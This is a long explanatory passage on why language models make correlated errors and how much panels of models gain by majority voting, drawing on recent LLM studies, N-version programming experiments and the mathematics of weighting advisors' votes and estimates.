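Goel and colleagues found higher CAPA in two pairs of models after instruction training. It rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.02 to 0.16 for Falcon3 and Mistral 7B. Instruction training can include several stages besides preference training, and these developers used their own data and methods, so we can't attribute the increase to one stage. Some of it may also reflect greater confidence, because CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign, and two models that favor the same answer score higher if they give it more probability.

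**A common prompt** also appears to make copies of one model err together. In an experiment by Begin and colleagues, giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their error correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without clearly changing accuracy. Varying the amount of randomness in the copies' answers lowered the correlation to 0.45, but accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points. The roles changed the copies' instructions but not the question. Different roles might change how the office's advisors interpret their photographs, but they can't supply missing evidence.

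**Training on other models' outputs** could pass on errors directly. An experiment that Goel and colleagues designed for another purpose supports this. They trained larger models on yes-or-no labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, and trained the same larger models on correct labels for comparison. They then tested the models on new questions. The larger model trained on the small model's labels was wrong about 3% of the time on questions that both the small model and the comparison model got right, and about 28% of the time on questions that only the comparison model got right. Each question had only two possible answers, so in the second case its wrong answers were the same as the small model's.

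Copying may not explain all of the difference. The questions the small model missed were probably harder, and just retraining on a different random half of the data changed about 10% of answers. A stronger test would be to train identical models on labels from different teachers and check whether each repeated its own teacher's mistakes. The experiment makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement between commercial models comes from developers training on one another's outputs.

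**Shared components** have consistent but observational support as a cause of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same developer or base architecture, and Jo and colleagues' clusters on Hugging Face followed similar lines. Models that share a base usually share training data too, so it is hard to separate the two effects. A small comparison by Goel and colleagues suggests that architecture matters less than common origin. It included two Falcon3 models, one a standard transformer and the other built on an alternative design called Mamba. Before instruction training, these two had a CAPA of 0.06 with each other, while neither exceeded 0.04 with the Llama or Mistral transformers.

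More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. This pattern, **convergence with capability**, is well documented, but its cause is unclear. More accurate models tend to be newer and to have had more training, possibly on more of the same material. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may also be increasingly concentrated on questions with very tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys. Goel and colleagues tested whether difficulty explained the trend by sorting questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was nearly constant across difficulty levels, rising slightly on the hardest questions. This counts against difficulty as the explanation, but they judged difficulty from the same models' answers, so the test has the weakness that Jo and colleagues identified.

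**Overlapping training text** is perhaps the most intuitive explanation, but it has the least direct evidence. Models trained on text that repeats a false claim could all learn that claim. Begin and colleagues suggest that knowledge common to all the models explains the correlation of 0.40 between families, and copies of Llama 3.1 8B already had a correlation of 0.36 before any training beyond the initial text. Because TruthfulQA covers misconceptions that people already hold and write about, it may show more shared error than other questions would. None of these experiments compared otherwise identical models trained on different texts, which would test the explanation directly. If shared text is the main cause, buying models from more developers would help the office only where those developers had used different sources, and a human analyst who had read the same sources might make the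 same mistake.

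## What panels of language models gain by voting

Correlated errors reduce what a panel gains by voting. Published tests seem to disagree about whether any gain is left, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing the vote with different baselines. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine language models that were right on 67.5% of questions on average. Their majority vote was right on 72.0%, which is 4.5 points better than the average member and about equal to the best one (71.8%). A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right on about 94%, or 22 points more.

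### Nine judges on four tests

The study, from May 2026, drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people answered every question. The most common human answer counts as correct. The main dataset, MNLI, and SNLI use the task described earlier, deciding how one sentence relates to another. In AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better fits a situation. Another 1,000 questions came from RewardBench, where the models had to pick the better of two responses to a request. The correct choice there doesn't depend on a poll.

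The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

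The effective number of judges hardly varied, although the tests differed a lot in difficulty. The vote's accuracy came closest to what independent judges would achieve on RewardBench, where it fell 7 percentage points short, compared with 22 on MNLI. But RewardBench looks worse when the majority's error rate is divided by the predicted rate. The majority was wrong on 7.3% of RewardBench questions, roughly fifteen times the predicted 0.5%, and on 28% of MNLI questions, almost five times the predicted 6%.

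The prediction for MNLI is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine judges who are each 67.5% accurate, because MNLI has three possible answers. If four judges are right and the other five split three to two between the wrong answers, the correct answer still wins. Wrong votes can't split on the office's yes-or-no questions, so AlphaNLI and RewardBench are closer to the office's case.

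A vote can improve on a single judge only where the judges disagree. On the 681 MNLI questions where they disagreed, the average judge was right 57% of the time and the majority 63%, which accounts for the whole 4.5-point gain in overall accuracy. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On 51 questions every judge was wrong, so no way of counting their votes could have raised the panel's accuracy above 94.9%.

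The judges also shared a bias on those 51 questions. On 26 of them, their typical mistake was to choose "contradiction" where people had chosen another answer, although contradiction was the correct answer to only 16.5% of all the questions.

### Changing the panel

Models from different companies can share many errors, so the office cannot count on avoiding them by buying one model from each company. On MNLI, the two OpenAI models had an error correlation of 0.44, as did the two Meta models, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. The gap between same-family and different-family pairs was larger on RewardBench (0.11, compared with 0.05 on MNLI). Two same-family pairs are too few to measure the effect of a shared developer precisely.

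A panel of only the best model from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93. Seven judges with the full panel's average correlation would have had about 2.09, so the selected models were more correlated than the panel as a whole. This fits Kim and Goel's finding that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers, or adding some randomness to the models' output didn't help either, leaving the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought) raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the effective number to 1.94. The vote's accuracy also fell, to 69.2%. *Nine Judges* suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, but it doesn't report how each judge's own accuracy changed, so weaker individual answers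 may explain some of the fall.

The average panel of five had an effective number of 1.96, and adding the other four judges raised it by only 0.22. The paper concludes from the average correlation that no panel of current models could exceed about 2.6, but this holds only if every new model is as correlated with the rest as these nine are with one another. One pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of only 0.16.

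Dropping a judge raised the vote's accuracy in six of nine cases. The largest gain, 1.3 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6), came from dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the effective number fell slightly. This is weak evidence that the panel was better off without that judge, because the interval barely excludes zero and the gain was the largest result from nine removals.

### Weighting the votes

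*Nine Judges* also tested three alternatives to a simple majority. The first weights each vote by the judge's accuracy on other questions with known answers. The second, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no known answers. It alternates between estimating the correct answers from the votes and estimating each judge's pattern of mistakes from those answers. The third uses known answers to give less weight to judges whose errors overlap.

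| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

At best, the first two methods closed about 11% of the gap between the simple majority and the independent ideal. Weighting votes using error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the vote worse on AlphaNLI.

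Weighting votes by accuracy could hardly have made a difference on MNLI. The judges' accuracies ranged only from 64.4% to 71.8%, so the five lowest weights add up to more than the four highest, and the answer with the most votes always wins. The weights could only break ties, which occurred on just 11 questions. We can therefore learn little from this test about what stronger weighting could achieve.

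The paper's conclusion that no weighting scheme could overcome the correlation is too strong. Following the best judge is a weighting scheme that puts all the weight on one vote, and on SNLI it reached 84.2%, closing almost half of the 14-point gap. In practice, such weights are hard to find before the answers are known.

### What the 22-point gap depends on

The human majority is a doubtful standard of truth on questions that divide people. The study drew a third of its questions from those with the most human disagreement, and 36 of the 51 questions that every judge missed came from this third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half the annotators chose the most popular answer. Some of the panel's shared errors may therefore be reasonable minority opinions.

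This can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. RewardBench doesn't use a human majority as its standard, and the judges' errors were even more correlated there.

The prediction of 94% also depends on how the study models difficulty. It sorted the questions into thirds by how much people disagreed, then simulated judges who erred independently within each third. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. The study also shuffled each judge's errors among the questions in the same third, which reduced the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.06.

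Human disagreement therefore explains little of the correlation, but questions can be hard for language models in ways that people don't notice. A measure that captured more of this difficulty would lower the prediction and shrink the gap, as in the dispute over null models.

*Nine Judges* estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on MNLI, and suggests that the lack of independence is specific to language models. But the comparison favours people, because the study simulated human panels by drawing at random from the same 100 answers per question that define the correct answer. A large enough human panel would therefore be right on every question, even if everyone shared a misconception.

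### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some of these models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, are newer than any of the nine judges. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%.

Manrique and colleagues found that the average model was right on 74.6% of questions, almost ten points less than the majority vote, and that only four of the fifteen models did better than the vote. They conclude that majority voting does not help, but an office that had picked one of these models at random would probably have been better off with the panel.

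The vote still fell well short of the independent ideal. Fifteen independent models with these accuracies would have been right more than 99% of the time, if their wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. In practice, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (This may overstate their agreement if the average includes questions that only one model missed.)

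At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 models picked options at random, at least one would be right on 98.7%. The figure is therefore no evidence for Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group has knowledge a vote can't recover. An office would also still need some way to tell which model to believe.

Some of the hardest questions were unfair to every model, and a larger panel would not have supplied the missing information. Two depended on a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another on a court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data.

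### Cases in favour of voting

A panel can gain from voting even when all its members are the same model. The three classifiers in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* all used Gemini 2.5 Flash to tell officials from members of the public:

- The first classifier heard the speaker along with five labelled examples from a fixed pool.
- The second used people who spoke at around the same time in the same meeting as its examples.
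- The third heard the speaker together with the previous and next speakers.

The three classifiers labeled 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of 1,761 human-labeled speakers correctly, and their majority vote labeled 87.7% correctly. The vote's one-point lead over the best classifier could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but its leads over the other two are statistically significant. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 94.3% of the time, so the panel achieved about a quarter of the gain over its average member that independent errors would have allowed.

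The panel benefited from having members that were about equally accurate, so weak classifiers did not often outvote a much stronger one. It also benefited because between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the others, and a majority vote of three corrects those errors and no others. The gain might have been larger if the third classifier had not also received the second's labels, which made their inputs less separate. For the office, this is some evidence that giving the same model different information can be worthwhile.

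Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, asked five small models which of about 65,000 Linux software packages involve cryptography. They calculated that the five were worth about 1.6 independent models. This figure measures how closely the models' yes votes match, whether those votes are right or wrong, so five perfect models would score 1 because they would always agree. It therefore isn't comparable with the 2.18 for the nine judges.

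To measure accuracy, Hirsch and colleagues labelled 390 packages by hand. With the first set of prompts, the vote was right on 73% of these, compared with 76% for the best model. After the researchers adapted the prompts to each model, the vote and the best model were both right on 85%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers used the same 390 packages to improve the prompts. A vote of four larger online models was right on 86%, compared with 84% for the best of them alone, a difference of about eight packages.

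The sample contained equal numbers of packages with zero, one, two, three, four and five yes votes from the small models. Those models had therefore disagreed on two thirds of the sample, a larger share than in the full collection. This makes them look less accurate than they would be on a typical package. The online models' votes were not used to select the sample, so the results are a poor basis for comparing the two panels.

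According to the summary in *Nine Judges*, the earlier paper *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed single large judges on six datasets. This helps someone choose between one large model and several small ones, but it doesn't show that a panel outperforms its own best member.

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues combined forecasts from twelve language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the combined forecasts and those of a crowd of 925 human forecasters. With only 31 questions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The comparison with humans also does not show how much the models gained from being combined.

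### Which comparison to use

The vote did better than the average member in every panel below but clearly worse than the best member in the Colombian study.

| Panel | Average member | Best member | Vote | Independent ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, MNLI | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% | over 99% |
| Three classifiers, council meetings | 85.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 94% |
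| Five small models, software, first prompts | 71% | 76% | 73% | – |
| Five small models, software, adapted prompts | 76% | 85% | 85% | – |
| Four online models, software | 83% | 84% | 86% | – |

(The software panels have no independent ideal because of how Hirsch and colleagues chose the sample.)

For an office that can't tell which of its advisors are more accurate, the right comparison is the average member's accuracy, because that is what it would expect if it chose one at random. Comparing the panel with its best member makes sense only if the office can identify that member in advance. The studies identified it afterwards, by marking every model's answers to the same questions.

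Choosing a single judge in advance can go wrong even when the new task resembles the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the nine judges on both SNLI and RewardBench. SNLI and MNLI use the same task with sentences from different sources, so an office might reasonably have picked Claude for MNLI too. On MNLI, Claude was right on 68.3% of questions, while the vote was right on 72.0%.

A short record makes it harder to pick the better advisor. Suppose one advisor is right 72% of the time and another 68%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. On 100 past cases, the weaker advisor would get the higher score nearly one time in five. With 1,000 cases this would happen less than 1% of the time, but few offices have that many resolved cases of the same kind. The Colombian result is a stronger argument for relying on one model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than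 each of the other fourteen.

The independent ideal is not an option that the office can buy. Its use is to show how much accuracy the correlation costs.

Comparing the vote with the best member doesn't measure correlation. *Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of Condorcet's theorem to language models. Lefort and colleagues had several models classify the tone of financial news. Voting improved performance only marginally, which they took as evidence that the models weren't independent. They also claimed that without independence, a majority vote should not beat the panel's best member.

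Whether a majority vote beats its best member does not, in general, show whether the members are independent. Three independent advisors with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% have a majority that is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker advisors can outvote the strongest. A majority can also beat its best member without independence, as in the earlier example where no two advisors were ever wrong on the same question. For the nine judges and the Colombian panel, the evidence for correlation is the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy it would have if members who were each as accurate voted independently.

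### Asking one model many times

Repeated sampling from one model is the limiting case of a panel, because the members differ only by chance. They all have the same accuracy, so no member is better than the average. If each sample starts fresh from the same prompt, de Finetti's description of correlated votes is exact.

Suppose the office uses a model that is right 95% of the time on three fifths of its questions, 60% of the time on another fifth, and 5% of the time on the last fifth. Its average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of nine samples is right on 74.7% of questions. Voting gains 3 points by correcting errors on the first group and 2.7 points on the second, but loses 1 point on the third, where the wrong answers outvote the few correct ones. However many samples the office takes, accuracy can't exceed 80%. The samples' errors have a correlation of 0.59, so nine samples are equivalent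 to about 1.6 independent judges.

Pooling copies of one model slightly lowered accuracy in Begin and colleagues' prediction market. Adding a different model can help because it may be right on questions that the first model gets wrong almost every time, and more samples from the first model can't correct those errors.

Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, compared repeated sampling with a panel of three small models on four tests of 200 questions each. These are the average results:

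| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One of the three models, chosen at random | 45.0% |
| Majority vote of the three models | 52.2% |
| Most common of five answers from Llama 3 8B | 54.6% |
| Best single model for each test | 55.6% |

Five answers from one model, Llama, beat the vote of three models on all four tests. The results don't include Llama's accuracy with a single answer, so they don't show that repetition made it more accurate. Llama may have been better than the other two models, which could outvote it on the panel. The figures may also be unreliable, because Kallem reports drawing 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which contains only 817.

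## Lessons from redundant software

Engineers took majority votes among imperfect programs long before anyone did so with language models. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and uses the output that most of them give. If each of three versions failed on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, the majority would fail on about three in a million.

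Some safety-critical systems have used a simpler form of the idea. The Airbus A310 runs two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Such systems don't have to identify which program is right, because they can switch to a safe state. But if both programs make the same mistake, their outputs match and the system keeps running.

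### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project, and accepted a program only if it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs, and counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from a reference program's.

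Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

Even programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those inputs too. If the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

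Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another because the rest of their code was different. Still, the first program failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than misconceptions that many people share. If so, the faults left in well-tested programs would be the ones most likely to coincide.

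Voting still helped a lot. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that the average trio of these programs was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average trio would have been more than 600 times as reliable as the average single program.

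### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how such failures could arise without any contact between teams. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a version fails on input *x*, if we choose the version at random from all those that teams might write. Two teams that work separately then both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

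$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the probability of a joint failure under independence. The second is the variance of θ across inputs, which is zero only if every input is equally likely to make a version fail. If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

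Littlewood and colleagues give an example in which 99% of inputs never cause a failure, and each of the rest has a probability θ between 0.1 and 0.7 of making a randomly chosen version fail. The average version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%. Once one version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the chance that the second also fails is 64%.

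This is the same mathematics as de Finetti's description of correlated votes, with θ equal to 1 − *Q*. Eckhardt and Lee proved that a majority of versions is, on average, at least as reliable as one version if values of θ below one half are at least as common as values equally far above it. Dietrich and Spiekermann later used the same condition in their jury theorem. Inputs with θ above one half correspond to misleading questions.

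Joint failures can increase the number of versions needed for a reliable majority even when no input has a θ above one half. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, θ never exceeds 0.1 and the average version fails on about two inputs in 10,000. Five independent versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but with the variation in θ it takes seventeen.

The formula describes the average pair of versions, so two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that estimating θ for even one input would require many independently written programs, which was usually too expensive when people had to write them.

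### Making some versions differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. If versions written with method A fail on input *x* with probability θ_A(*x*), and those written with method B with probability θ_B(*x*), one version of each kind will fail together with probability

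$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

Versions written with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Suppose versions written with method A have a 2% chance of failing on each input in one half of the inputs and never fail on the other half, while method B has the opposite pattern. Every version then fails on 1% of inputs on average. Two versions from method A fail together on 0.02% of inputs, which is twice the rate for independent versions. A version from method A and a version from method B never fail together. If versions from method B were equally likely to fail on every input, the covariance would be zero, and a version from A and a version from B would fail independently.

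A new method therefore helps to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard. For systems that take a majority vote of three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for assigning methods to versions without relying on conditions that can't be checked in practice.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI coding agents, language models that can write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They made 69 attempts, combining five agent systems and 23 models with Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight attempts produced programs that passed 200 random tests, and Ron and colleagues ran those programs on a million inputs.

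| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Nearly all the joint failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which is larger if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle. When the points are close together but nearly in a straight line, that circle can be very large, so these programs could wrongly report that the points didn't fit.

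Programs in all three languages made this mistake. Within each language, two or more programs failed together on 419 inputs, while at most 24 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent system didn't reliably help either, although none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

Ron and colleagues then tested all 17,296 possible trios. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on about 0.3 inputs out of the million.

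The published totals show what voting removed and what it left. They imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two other programs shared failures on 10 further inputs. On every other input, at most one program failed, so any trio was right. This divides the trios into three groups:

- 5,406 trios included at least two of the 18 programs and failed on all 419 inputs.
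- 46 trios included the other pair and failed on 10 inputs.
- 11,844 trios never failed.

Voting was most effective against the worst program. At least 10,040 of its 10,469 failures were on inputs that every other program got right, so the other two members of a trio always outvoted it on those inputs. This accounts for much of the improvement in the average. Discarding that program, without any voting, would have lowered the average for single programs to 173 failures.

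Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. A program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18 with the fault, and a randomly chosen panel of three has a 31% chance of including a majority of them. The chance falls to 27% for panels of five and 19% for panels of nine. It keeps falling because fewer than half of the programs have the fault. A vote of all 48 would have been right on every input.

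Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results show that voting protects a user against an unusually bad program that has passed its initial tests, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on one such program. The experiment also used only one specification, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program.

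### Two hundred programming problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) covers many more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three kinds of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, the remaining programs passed every test for their problem 88% of the time individually, 90% in votes of three and 91% in votes of five.

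They also compared these gains with the gains that independent failures would have allowed. Overall, three versions achieved 43% of the possible gain and five achieved 44%. The result depended mainly on whether the versions came from different models:

| Versions | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| Different models | 44% | 44% |
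| Same language | 37% | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% | 44% |
| Same kind of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| Different kinds of prompt | 44% | 44% |

The choice of models also mattered. Five-version sets drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models with the least correlated failures, achieved 69% of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS passed every test 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the strongest pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini.

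The independent benchmark in this study treats all of a problem's tests as equally hard. The missing gain therefore reflects both varying difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee's variance term describes, and any mistakes the models share for other reasons. Nogueira and colleagues partly addressed this by separating ordinary tests from those at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted input. In both groups, failures coincided more often than independence predicts, and the excess was greater on the extreme inputs.

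They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when they needed to examine how the grid's values were arranged. Programs that fail on different inputs may therefore reflect the same misconception, as two of the students' programs did in 1986. A vote can still correct such failures where they don't coincide, but they may coincide on other inputs.

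### What applies to advice

Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies to the office's panel because it requires only that some questions be harder than others. The office's question serves as the specification, and every advisor receives the same wording. Ron and colleagues trace some failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles, although the mistake about circles seems to have come from the difficulty of the problem. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from an unclear specification. Shape of Code reports no known published study that tests how much a common specification contributes to common mistakes. Keeping teams apart can make unclear requirements harder to correct. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because the necessary restrictions would have limited communication between software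 and system engineers, which helps them catch errors in the requirements.

The ratios from these experiments don't carry over to the office's advisors, because correlation multiplies joint failures far more when failures are rare. If two programs each fail on 0.07% of inputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they fail together about 430 times as often as independent programs would. At the same correlation, two advisors who are each wrong 30% of the time are both wrong only 1.7 times as often as independent advisors would be.

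A more important difference is that engineers can check programs against a reference. Knight and Leveson's reference program had already passed several million tests in an earlier project, and they found and corrected all 45 faults in the students' programs by comparing them with it. Engineers can generate as many inputs as they like, reject weak programs before any vote, and repair a shared fault everywhere it occurs. The office can't generate thousands of realistic treaty disputes with known answers, and if it learns that its advisors were wrong about one dispute, it may still not know how to prevent the next mistake.

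Some engineers with no reference to check against have tested two versions of a program against each other and accepted any output on which they agreed. Knight and Leveson warned that this misses faults the versions share. Among the 48 programs written by coding agents, about 14% of pairs share the 419 failures, and comparing the two programs in such a pair might never reveal the mistake. An office that treats agreement between its advisors as proof could miss shared mistakes in the same way.

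Even with a reference, testing has limits. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between versions at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. According to Littlewood and colleagues, even being 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in a thousand uses takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. By the same calculation, the office would need about 460 past questions without a unanimous mistake to be 99% confident that its panel makes such mistakes on fewer than 1% of questions.

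## Weighting and choosing advisors with correlated errors

An office with a record of past cases can use it to test its panel, to give some advisors' answers more weight, and to drop advisors who add little. To weight or drop advisors well, it has to know how accurate they are and how much their errors overlap.

### The best weights for independent votes

If advisors err independently, the best weight for each yes-or-no vote is the logarithm of the odds that the advisor is right:

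$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this rule in 1982. It follows from Bayes' theorem if a breach and no breach are equally likely before the vote and each advisor is as accurate in one case as in the other. A yes from an advisor with accuracy *p* then multiplies the odds of a breach by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the office adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no other rule is more accurate on average when errors are independent. For questions with *K* possible answers, the weight in the paper is log[(*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)].

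With natural logarithms, an advisor who is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 0.41, and the weight rises to 0.85 at 70%, 1.39 at 80% and 2.20 at 90%. In the earlier panel of three independent advisors with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, a simple majority was right only 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always matches the best advisor's answer. It would take six advisors at 60% to outvote one at 90%. An advisor who tosses a coin gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because the opposite of its answer is usually right.

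These weights count shared evidence more than once. Suppose the office has one advisor that is right 80% of the time and two copies of a model that is right 70% of the time. The copies' combined weight is 1.69 and the better advisor's is 1.39, so the copies outvote the better advisor whenever they disagree with it, and the panel is right only 70% of the time. The second copy adds no information. If the office counted the two copies as one advisor, it would follow the better advisor and be right 80% of the time.

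The double counting also makes the office overconfident. When all three agree, the formula gives a 95.6% probability that they are right, but the true probability is 90.3%.

Copies are easy to discount, but partly correlated votes are harder because the best rule depends on how likely each complete pattern of votes is, both when there is a breach and when there is none. Nine advisors can produce 512 such patterns. If their votes were independent, the office would need to know only the nine advisors' accuracies.

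### Weights for numerical estimates

The problem is simpler if the office asks how many missiles the partner has, because a weighted average of estimates depends only on variances and covariances. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the advisors' errors, a table with each advisor's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. If each advisor's errors average out to zero, the weights that add up to 1 and give the smallest variance are

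$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. For two advisors whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *r*, the second advisor's weight is

$$w_2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - r\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Suppose the office already has one advisor with an error variance of 1 and can add a second.

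| Second advisor's standard deviation | Correlation with the first | Second advisor's weight | Combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 |

The independent advisor in the second row is more useful than the correlated one in the first row, although its typical error is twice as large. If the first advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 10 missiles, adding the accurate but correlated advisor reduces this to 9.5, and adding the less accurate but independent one reduces it to 8.9. But the office has to use the right weights, because a plain average with the less accurate advisor would have 1.25 times the variance of the first advisor alone.

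### Negative and unstable weights

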